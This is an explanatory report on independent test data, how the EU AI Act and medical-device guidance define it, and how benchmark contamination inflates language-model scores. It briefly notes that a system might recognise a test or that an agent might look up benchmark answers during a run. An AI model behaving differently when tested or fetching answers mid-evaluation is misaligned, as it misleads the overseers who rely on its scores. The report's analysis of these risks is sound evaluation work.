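# Independent test data and other machine learning concepts fixed in AI regulation

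## What a held-out test can show, and how rules refer to it

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. A held-out test scores the model on examples that played no part in building it. The method dates from around 1960, and lawmakers have since used its terms in rules for artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines training, validation and testing data separately and attaches duties to them. These terms fit a model with one task, one training run and one release. But the most capable models of 2026 learn from much of the web, train further on tasks that resemble tests, and change after release. How much the legal terms still guarantee for such models depends on what a held-out test can prove and on how firmly each rule fixes the method.

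### Training, validation and testing

Suppose a developer wants a program to tell harmful moles from harmless ones in photographs. The training procedure sets the program's parameters using labelled photographs, which are the training data. The developer then compares scores on validation data to make decisions that training does not settle, such as how large the model should be, how long to train it and which of several versions to keep. Testing data are used last, for what *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, calls "an independent evaluation" to confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

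Test data is kept separate because a score on the training data is almost no evidence of how a model will do on new data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which every input is unique and a program memorises the whole training set. It scores perfectly by looking up each answer, but can only guess when given a new input. This failure is called overfitting, and it occurs when a model learns accidents of its training examples instead of a pattern that applies to new ones. Large neural networks have ample capacity to overfit. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) recounts an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The network still reached zero training error, though no pattern connected the pictures to their labels. The same kind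 of network trained on the true labels also reaches zero training error, but it classifies new pictures well, so only a test on new pictures can distinguish the two.

Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs may have made the first such split, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). He had punch cards holding 1,800 characters handwritten by 50 people. He trained on 40 writers, tested on the other 10, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. The method spread in the late 1980s because DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent years funding projects that made grand promises, and it could not judge their progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, DARPA began to set concrete problems with public training data and to score everyone on unseen data. Officials could then use the scores to judge progress without knowing how the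 systems worked.

### The guarantee

Suppose the model is fixed, and a tester draws n items independently from the population of cases in which people will use it. The measured accuracy is the share of those n items that the model gets right. The true accuracy is the share it would get right over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

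For 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69; dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. A model that scores 90% on such a test can therefore report a true accuracy between 85.7% and 94.3%, by a procedure that misleads at most once in twenty draws of the test items. Precision is expensive. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. (*Dive into Deep Learning* arrives at roughly 15,000 because it bounds the error in one direction only.)

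In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding showed that the average of n independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The same limit holds for falling short by t or more, so the probability of a gap that large in either direction is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula. Each item's mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, is such a quantity, provided that the model was fixed without reference to the items. The proof fails on training data, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* shows in detail, because the model was fitted to those items and their marks are therefore no longer independent draws with the true accuracy as their expected value.

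The formula does not depend on the model's size, design or training method. By contrast, classical attempts to predict performance from the training data alone carry an error term that grows with the number of parameters. This makes these predictions useless once parameters outnumber examples, as they normally do in neural networks. *Dive into Deep Learning* estimates that a guarantee in advance might require trillions of examples. Rule-makers who wanted a defensible number for a system whose inner workings nobody can interpret therefore had good reason to choose the held-out test.

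### What the guarantee assumes

It needs four things to be true:

- The test items did not influence the model.
- The items represent the use.
- The model in use is the model that the tester scored.
- The model's behaviour in the test is a sample of its behaviour in use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka state the core statistical conditions more briefly: the data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. They also assume implicitly that the model and its behaviour stay constant, because they write the model as a single function f. Nobody needed to spell out that assumption for a digit reader of the 1990s.

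Test data can influence a model even when none of it appears in the training data. A developer who tests, revises and tests again is using the scores as a guide, which Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook called "training on the testing data". If the developer fixes 20 versions before testing any of them, the margin of error on 1,000 items widens only from 4.3 to 5.8 points. If each version responds to earlier scores, the error can be far larger in the worst case. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* demonstrates this with programs that guess at random between two answers. The developer keeps the programs that happened to beat 50% on the test and combines their answers by majority vote. With 1,000 programs and 1,000 items, the vote scores about 71% on the test, by a normal approximation, but still 50% on new data.

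Testing each version on fresh items restores the guarantee but requires far more data. By the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), 20 successive versions at the same 5.8-point margin need 20,000 items, where one shared set had 1,000. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) offer a procedure that needs less data by limiting how much each answer reveals about the test set. The problem has returned with software that proposes updates to itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) claims its guarantee only where each candidate update is fixed before anyone collects the sample used to test it.

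In practice, overfitting to test sets has been milder than the worst case. Researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, following the original procedures, and then rescored models published over several years. Every model lost accuracy, but models that did better on the old items also did better on the new ones, which is evidence against heavy overfitting to the old tests. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for a regulator, because a legal threshold applies to the accuracy figure itself, which fell on the new test sets.

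The more likely cause of that loss is that the new pictures differed slightly from the old ones, which is a failure of representation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures a larger failure of this kind in classifiers that flag malicious prompts to a language model. The score was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same collections as its training data, but 0.912 on prompts from collections that were held out entirely. Both figures come from held-out prompts, but only the lower one is evidence of how the classifier performs on prompts from a source new to the developer. Neither split is wrong in itself, and the review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

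Constancy is required because the theorem concerns one function. An update produces a new function, and the old score proves nothing about it without further argument. The behavioural assumption used to be trivially true, since an image classifier returns the same output for the same picture whether or not it is being tested. But if a system can recognise a test, or look up the answers during one, someone has to check whether the assumption holds.

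Even a test that meets all four conditions may measure the wrong thing. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer app advertised as detecting melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. A large random sample would confirm that program's score to within a fraction of a percentage point, even though the program misses every melanoma. The bound applies only to the score, and no number of test items can establish whether the score captures the property that a rule concerns, which psychologists call construct validity.

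### How current models are trained

In pretraining, one stage of building today's leading models, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The text needs no human labels, so companies can gather large amounts of it from the web. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that an evaluator therefore no longer knows, and cannot control, what the model has already seen. When information about the test answers reaches a model through its training text, researchers call this contamination.

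Post-training is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. Part of it uses examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks often have checkable answers, as when the model solves a mathematics problem or writes code that must pass tests, so they can look much like evaluation items.

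An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It works through a task in many steps, choosing each action based on the last result. One run may contain hundreds of actions and still produce a single score.

The AI Act's term for the underlying model is "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A tester can describe and sample the theorem's "population of use" for a mole classifier, but somebody has to choose that population for a general-purpose model.

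### How a method enters the law

A technical method can appear in several levels of legal text, which differ in how binding they are and how hard they are to change. The EU's system has the most explicit set of levels.

| Level | Example | Force | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory definition | "Testing data" in Article 3 | Binding wherever the Act uses the term | Parliament and Council, by amending the Act |
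| Essential requirement | "An appropriate level of accuracy" in Article 15 | Binding on high-risk AI systems | Parliament and Council, by amending the Act |
| Harmonised standard | A European standard on quality management | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for those who follow it | Standards bodies, then Commission review |
| Regulator's guidance | Commission guidelines on what counts as an AI system | Not binding, but a sign of how the authority will act | The authority itself |

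High-risk AI systems are those in uses that the Act singles out, such as education, law enforcement and medical devices. According to the European Ombudsman, the EU's "New Approach" has since 1985 limited product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this is meant to keep legislation technology-neutral and fit for the future. Article 15 follows this approach by requiring a result without specifying a method. Article 3 departs from it by putting a method, the three-way division of data, in the statute. However, a definition imposes no duty by itself and takes effect only where another article uses the defined term.

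Standards are voluntary, but providers (the companies that place systems on the market under their own names) have a strong reason to follow them. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard gets a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof", so an authority must show that the system breaks the law. A provider may use another method, but must then show that its system complies. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI had been published in the Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the trade site Ingenieros.es.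 That standard covers quality management, so it creates no presumption about accuracy.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a document containing only recommendations cannot support the presumption of conformity. Drafters therefore have to write requirements that an assessor can check, and the more exactly those requirements describe a present-day technique, the sooner they will need revision.

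Legislation and standards are slow to revise. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to *AI Act* (2025), by the European Parliament's research service, the Act was published in July 2024, was amended in 2026 and should take full effect in 2028. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, and the first took more than three years to reach the Journal. The European Ombudsman also pressed the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness in how the standards bodies work, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Under *Article 41* of the Act, the Commission can bypass the standards process by adopting its own technical requirements, called common specifications. Guidance is quicker still, since an authority can reissue it without a legislature or a standards committee.

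"Freezing" here means that a text fixes a method and then changes more slowly than the practice it describes. A frozen method can remain sound. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, still holds, and a statute could rely on it indefinitely. Fixed text is also useful because a company planning a product over several years needs to know which test it will face, and an authority needs to apply the same test to every applicant. Freezing becomes a problem when developers change how they build models and one of the four assumptions stops holding, but the text still gives the score the same legal weight.

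## What the rules mean by independent test data

Rules usually use the word "independent" to require that test items have not influenced the model. The word has at least four meanings in machine learning and auditing, and a test can satisfy any one of them while failing the other three.

### Four meanings of "independent"

Item separation means that no test item appears in the training or validation data. Suppose the developer of the mole classifier has ten photographs of each patient's mole and shuffles them all before dividing them into training and test sets. No photograph is in both sets, so the developer has item separation. But nearly every patient has photographs in both, and a program that has learned to recognise a particular mole can reproduce its label. If the developer's own staff then test 20 versions and keep the one with the best test score, item separation is the only kind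 of independence the test has.

Statistical independence means that the test items carry no more information about the training data than any other draw from the same population would. For example, the developer of a program that sorts messages to a shop's help desk might draw training messages at random from the incoming stream, then separately draw test messages from the same stream. Many customers write exactly "Where is my order?", so some test messages also appear in the training data and item separation fails. The overlap does not bias the score, because the same short messages will keep arriving in use. Deleting them from the test could make the program look worse than it is. The other two kinds of independence fail if the developer's staff run the test and use the scores to choose a version.

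Separation from development choices means that nobody used test results to build the model or pick a version. Suppose a developer sets the test photographs aside, finishes the mole classifier, has staff run the test once and publishes the result, whatever it is. Unknown to the developer, a hospital had sent many of its files twice, and a third of the test photographs are copies of training photographs. No test result guided development, but the score still partly measures how well the classifier memorized its training photographs.

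Evaluator independence means that the testers did not build the model and do not answer to the people who did. A government laboratory could meet this condition and still run a poor test. It might use a public photograph collection that the developer had used to train the classifier, report each score to the developer, and retest after every revision until the classifier passed.

Hoeffding's bound requires two of these properties. The test items must be statistically independent of all the data that shaped the model, and test results must have played no part in development choices. The mole photographs show that item separation is not enough, and the help desk shows that it is not strictly necessary. It is still a useful check because a computer can easily find copies. The bound does not require evaluator independence, but a regulator who was not present has more reason to believe independent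 testers' reports about the data and the procedure.

An assessor would also need different evidence for each property. Comparing files can establish item separation. The assessor needs records of where every item came from to establish statistical independence, and a log of every time someone saw a test score to establish separation from development choices. Contracts and reporting lines show whether the evaluators are independent.

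### The AI Act's definitions

The AI Act defines each kind of data by its use. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, training data are for fitting a system's "learnable parameters" (point 29). Validation data are for evaluating the trained system and tuning its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process" (point 30), including settings such as model size. A validation data set may be separate from the training set or part of it, "either as a fixed or variable split" (point 31). A variable split covers cross-validation, in which a developer divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five times, each time holding back a different part for checking. Testing data are for "an independent evaluation" that confirms the system's expected performance before release (point 32).

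In point 32, "independent" describes the evaluation rather than the data, and the definition does not specify what the evaluation must be independent of. The surrounding points support some interpretations better than others.

The wording of the rules gives good support for reading "independent" to mean that test data must be kept separate from development choices. If a developer tunes a model's settings based on its scores on a dataset, that dataset meets the definition of validation data, whatever the developer calls it. The word "confirm" also supports this reading, since a developer can confirm an expectation only if that expectation rests on other evidence. The rules are less clear about picking the best of several finished versions, because a provider could argue that selection is not tuning.

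Lawmakers expressly allowed validation data to overlap with training data but gave no such permission for testing data. The natural inference is that testing data must not share items with training data.

The case for statistical independence is weaker. A provider who split one patient's photographs between training and testing could argue that the items are separate and that the definition requires no more. An authority could read independence into Article 10(3), which requires data sets to have "the appropriate statistical properties". But the only example in Article 10(3) concerns the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

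Point 32 does not require an outside evaluator. Point 21 of the same article defines a conformity assessment body as one that carries out "third-party" assessment, including testing, so lawmakers had a term for an outside tester but did not use it to define testing data. These bodies assess some high-risk systems under a separate procedure. For the uses listed in Annex III, their role is currently limited to biometric systems, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. They also assess AI in some regulated products.

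### "Whenever such data sets are used"

The main duty concerning testing data is in Article 10, which covers high-risk systems (separate duties apply to general-purpose models). Under paragraph 1, providers of systems that involve training a model must develop them from training, validation and testing sets that meet certain quality criteria, "whenever such data sets are used". The paragraph's original and amended wordings are both in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*.

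Paragraphs 2 to 4 set out the criteria. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, write down their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for bias and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

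These criteria do not include independence. A testing set that copied a good training set would be just as relevant, representative and well documented as the original. Only the definition in point 32 rules out such a copy, and it relies on the word "independent", which the regulation does not define.

The phrase "whenever such data sets are used" can be read in two ways. It may allow a provider to do without testing data, so the criteria would have nothing to apply to. Or it may only recognise that some projects don't need one of the sets. For instance, a developer who copies all the settings from an earlier model may need no validation data.

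The modest reading fits the rest of the Act better. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics defined in advance, and a provider could hardly show the accuracy Article 15 requires without a test. But a provider who evaluates a system only on validation data has used no testing data in the Act's sense, and Article 10 does not clearly require them to obtain any.

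For high-risk systems that involve no model training, such as a program that applies hand-written rules to benefit claims, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to testing data. Lawmakers evidently still expect such systems, because the Omnibus includes a code for "symbolic AI and expert systems" in its new list of types that assessment bodies may apply to cover. A system of hand-written rules has no training data, so "independent" must mean independent of something else, most plausibly the cases that developers consulted while writing and correcting the rules. If the word has one meaning throughout the Act, that meaning cannot be limited to separation from training data.

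There is a good argument for defining testing data by function. The Act requires no fixed ratio between the sets, no random split and no minimum number of items, so a provider can comply by collecting new cases after training has finished. A rule requiring a split of one original collection would not allow this. The drawback is uncertainty, since two providers can run tests of very different strength and both call them independent.

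### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

The Commission's April 2021 proposal already divided data into training, validation and testing data. It described the test as an independent evaluation of the "trained and validated" system. Those quoted words placed the test after tuning, so their omission from the final Act slightly weakens the textual argument that the test must be separate from development choices. Paragraph 6 is probably the reason for the omission. The proposal required only appropriate data governance practices for systems that train no model. The final Act applies the testing-data criteria to these systems, and "trained and validated" does not fit a system of hand-written rules.

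The proposal also lacked the words "whenever such data sets are used", and it required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" without qualification. Negotiators therefore softened the duties around testing data between 2021 and 2024 but kept "independent evaluation".

The Digital Omnibus of 8 July 2026 again left the definition of testing data unchanged. In Article 3, the European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of smaller companies, but they did not change points 29 to 32. In Article 10, they adjusted the cross-references in paragraphs 1 and 6 and moved paragraph 5, on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, into a new Article 4a. The unchanged definition is only weak evidence that lawmakers reconsidered the concept of testing data and still approved of it, because the amendment mainly addressed implementation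 problems, such as late standards.

The amendment did delay Article 10, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

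Article 10 may never apply in full to some regulated products. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 10, where EU product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027.

Article 10 does not apply directly to aviation or machinery. When the Commission makes the relevant rules under aviation law, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. For machinery, it must add the relevant requirements to an annex of the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. In both sectors, the meaning of "independent" will depend on how far those rules keep the Act's wording.

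### The unfinished dataset standard

A harmonised standard could settle what an independent evaluation requires. The relevant draft European standard is prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets in AI. The project began on 5 September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The engineering group of the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC is responsible for it. The Commission asked these two European standards bodies to write standards for the Act. The draft's scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, covers training, validation and test data for "any AI technology". The standard is meant to provide ways to measure qualities such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, but the scope does not list independence among its examples.

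The draft itself addressed independence. Davenport (2025), the group's convenor, outlined the version of 25 June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Section 11 of that version covered the use of datasets, "especially semantic independence of testing data". The outline does not define the phrase, but "semantic" suggests that two items with the same content should count as one even if their words or pixels differ. Such a rule would go further than item separation and could cover the mole photographs that a random shuffle split between both sets. It would not obviously stop a developer from choosing a model version by its test score.

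Progress has been slow, partly because too few people are contributing. Davenport asked for more input, especially on dataset governance and life cycle. He said the group was not standardising paragraph 5 of Article 10, partly because it lacked the knowledge to turn a phrase like "strictly necessary" into a standard. Six months later, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the dataset standard still had no working draft, with the status note "More contributions needed". At a meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the delays across the AI standards largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

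The standard was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. On 21 October the European Parliament's research service reported that every standard except the one on quality management was still in development. The standards bodies had missed an initial deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. A provider preparing for December 2027 therefore has no harmonised standard on datasets to follow, and must work out and defend its own interpretation of "independent".

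The European Commission explains that when such a standard is referenced in the Official Journal, an annex will match its clauses to the Act's legal requirements. That annex should show whether following the clause on semantic independence helps a provider establish compliance with Article 10.

The publication process also affects how easily outsiders can correct the text. Drafts are confidential until the public enquiry, when interested parties can comment through their national standards bodies. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards on an accelerated track may skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. If prEN 18284 is handled this way, a well-founded objection to its treatment of independence could come too late to change the first edition. Providers could meanwhile rely on that edition for a presumption of conformity.

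### The medical-device principle

Medical-device regulators have been more specific about statistical independence, but in documents with less legal force. In October 2021, the US FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published ten guiding principles titled *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. Under the fourth, "Training Data Sets Are Independent of Test Sets", developers should keep the sets "appropriately independent of one another" and address all potential sources of dependence, including patients, sites and data acquisition methods.

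The three named sources of dependence call for different precautions. To deal with dependence between patients' records, a developer puts all of one patient's photographs on the same side of the split. To deal with dependence from sites and equipment, the developer has to hold out whole clinics. Suppose one clinic sees mostly suspected melanomas and photographs them under a bluish lamp. A program can learn to treat a blue tint as a sign of melanoma. It will then score well on new patients from that clinic and badly elsewhere, and testing on held-out clinics exposes the shortcut. The malicious-prompt classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* showed the same pattern outside medicine.

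The number of patients also affects the margin of error. If 1,000 test photographs show only 100 patients, ten photographs each, the patients are the independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to 100 average marks, one per patient, and guarantees a margin of 13.6 percentage points instead of 4.3. Keeping the test patients out of the training data does not reduce this margin.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) issued an international version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, on 27 January 2025. It lists the same sources of dependence and adds a sentence: "The extent of external validation is proportionate to risk." External validation usually means testing on data from places that supplied none of the development data. A split by patient might therefore be enough for a low-risk device, while a high-risk one might need evidence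 from new hospitals. This flexibility, like the word "appropriately", has a practical justification, because only a few hospitals may have cases of a rare disease, and holding one out could remove much of the training data.

Neither version addresses whether developers may look at test scores while they work. Both mention overfitting, but under the principles on model design and on retraining after release. A developer could follow the fourth principle and still choose among 20 versions by test score, because the training and test sets would remain independent of each other. The eighth principle calls for sound test plans and for performance evidence obtained independently of the training data, but it does not specify who runs the test or how often.

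In the 2025 text, IMDRF also addresses generative AI. It notes that devices may contain foundation models, large models meant for many uses, whose origins the manufacturer does not control. The manufacturer may therefore not know which patients, clinics or cameras contributed to the training data. Even if it separates its own data carefully, it may be unable to rule out the dependence that the principle describes.

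Both documents are guidance. IMDRF presents its principles as "a call to action" to standards organisations and regulators. The principles do not count as the EU product legislation that could justify limiting Article 10 under the new Article 2(13).

### How the texts compare

The table separates what each text requires from what a reader has to infer. It leaves out draft Annex 22, a proposed European rule for AI in medicine manufacturing that covers test data in more detail.

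| Text | Legal force | Item separation | Statistical independence | Separation from development choices | Evaluator independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3(32) and 10(1) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Implied | Arguable | Implied for tuning, less clear for choosing a version | Not required for testing data |
| AI Act, Article 10(6), systems that train no model | Binding from the same dates | No training data to separate | No training data to compare | Implied | Not required for testing data |
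| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA, principle 4 | Guidance | Required by implication | Explicit, naming patient, site and data acquisition | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| IMDRF, principle 4 | International guidance | Required by implication | Explicit, with external validation in proportion to risk | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| prEN 18284, outline of June 2025 | None yet; voluntary once published | Likely | Likely in part, through "semantic independence" | Open | Open |
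| EU aviation and machinery law | Depends on further Commission acts | Open | Open | Open | Open |

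## Web-scale training data and test items the model has already seen

An assessor can establish item separation by comparing the training and test files, provided that someone holds both and everyone agrees what counts as a copy. For a mole classifier trained on a few thousand photographs, the comparison takes an afternoon, and the developer only has to keep the two sets of photographs apart. A general-purpose model learns from a large part of the web, and its test is often a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. The test items may have been online for years before a company gathered its training text, so its developers have to find them in that text and remove them.

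### How test items reach the training data

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for exact strings and used it to search 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls from early 2025 and two public collections for training language models, the Pile and DCLM-baseline. They split each test question into overlapping 50-character strings and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of those strings appeared in a collection. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, were dirty. The share was 40.1% for SQuAD, a reading test, but there they searched for the passage, which comes from Wikipedia, instead of the question. Across the benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

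Benchmark authors often take their items from the web, as with the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. Other people copy benchmark items into quizzes and new benchmarks, or quote them in papers and blog posts, and a few items match online text by coincidence. New benchmarks start clean, but their share of dirty items grows over time. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, no items were dirty in the two older collections, but 0.9% were in a crawl from January 2025 and 2.0% were in a later one.

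Finding a test item on the web does not prove that a model learned it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They then had GPT-4o reword 100 other MMLU questions so that each described its subject indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points. The drop is consistent with the models having memorised the original wording, but rewording can also make a question harder. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only one of the six whose accuracy did not fall.

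Developers filter their training text for test items, usually by looking for shared strings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured what such filters miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 (all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data) for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the competitive programming problems in a CodeForces set. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. In a separate experiment, they mixed duplicates of some items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into training data at about the rate they had estimated for real training data, 4 in 10,000. Scores on other MuSR items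 rose by 10 to 11 points.

Some of these duplicates can hardly be called leaks. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which thousands of programmers have done independently of MBPP. If people will use the model to write the same common functions, the overlap doesn't bias the score, just as repeated messages don't bias the test of a help-desk program. But it does bias the score as a measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar programming problems.

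The same team also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, although the Olmo developers had reported ZebraLogic scores. The developers have since fixed the error. They had full access to their data, ran a standard filter and published everything. If a regulator had asked them to certify that the test items were separate from the training data, they could have signed a false statement in good faith.

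### Five kinds of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the precaution that each one defeats. By its definition, a leak inflates a score when information about the answer reaches the system by a route other than the ability the score is meant to measure. The classification separates leaks that arrive through training from those that arrive during the test. It then divides training leaks by whether the information concerns the item itself, the evidence behind the item, the event that later settled the answer, or the population from which the item comes.

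| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | A web crawl copies a public benchmark into the training text | Keeping the items private, or removing them and their answers from the training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | A private genomics test draws on published case reports, which are also in the training text | Tracing each item's sources, or writing items that combine several sources |
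| Temporal | The outcome that settled the answer | A test asks for a disease's causal gene from early evidence, but the training text already reports the discovery | Asking about matters still unresolved when the training data end |
| Distributional | The pattern of the items | A model solves new word problems on a familiar template, then fails when someone changes the names and numbers | Scoring altered versions that test the same ability |
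| Acquired | The answers, during the test | An agent searches the web and finds the benchmark with its answers | Isolating the test and reviewing the record of the run |

Their central claim is that a private held-out test set prevents only direct contamination. The developers of the genomics test could keep every question private, and the model could still recall the case reports from which they wrote the questions. Even if a test about the causal gene were new and shared no sentence with the training text, the model would know the answer from its training. Similarly, a new word problem can be private but follow a template the model has already seen. Careful handling of training data also doesn't prevent an agent from looking up answers during a run.

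Angulo and her co-authors classify exposure as direct contamination if holding out the benchmark would have prevented it. A translated or reworded copy therefore counts as direct, because it was made from the test item. An exercise written independently, like most functions for flattening a list, counts as distributional. An auditor who finds both in a training set may be unable to tell them apart.

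In the AI Act's terms, a private test set provides item separation. Derivative, temporal and distributional contamination can each break statistical independence even when item separation holds. Whether they do depends on the claim the test is meant to support, because prior exposure is not a fault in itself. A model that has learned from the case reports helps a hospital that wants software to match patients with known gene disorders, but its test score misleads a laboratory that hopes to discover new genes.

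The categories work better as a checklist than as a measuring instrument. When two outside coders applied them to published documents, their median agreement per category was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement was about whether a category applied at all. Angulo and colleagues have not yet tried the taxonomy on a broad set of known leaks. In their audit of 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, only 5% fully described a control against direct contamination, and none covered all five types.

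### What a leak does to the margin of error

Suppose that a model would answer 60% of a test's items correctly if it had seen none of them. Now suppose that 30% of the items leaked, and that the model gets 95% of those right. It scores

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.705,

or 70.5%. The score overstates the model's ability by 10.5 points, which is the leaked share (0.30) times the gain on each leaked item (0.35).

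More items do not help if they come from the same pool. By Hoeffding's formula, 1,000 items give a margin of 4.3 points, so the tester reports a range from 66.2% to 74.8%. With 10,000 items, the range narrows to between 69.1% and 71.9%. The true figure of 60% is outside both. With more than about 170 items, a range centred on 70.5% excludes 60%, and every further item makes the tester more confident of the wrong number. The formula is still correct, but it bounds only the distance between the measured score and the model's average on this pool, which no longer resembles the cases the model will meet in use.

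Leaked items are hard to find. A tester who knew which they were would only need to drop them, leaving 700 clean items, an expected score of 60% and a margin of 5.1 points.

### Leaked test sets in four base models

A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a new question. The researchers let each model continue past its answer until it hit a length limit, then compared the additional text with the rest of the test set.

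An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all the options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had appeared in its input. The text could differ in capitals and spacing but not in wording. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, met this standard for 96.3% of HumanEval. After solving one problem, it wrote the next four in order, including the original misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

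To measure how much the scores depended on the leaked items, the researchers counted every answer to them as wrong and recalculated each model's average over the 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Adjusted average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 |
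| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last, while the models from Tencent (Hy3) and DeepSeek lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. A base model can therefore train on web-scale data without heavy leakage and score well on these benchmarks without reciting them.

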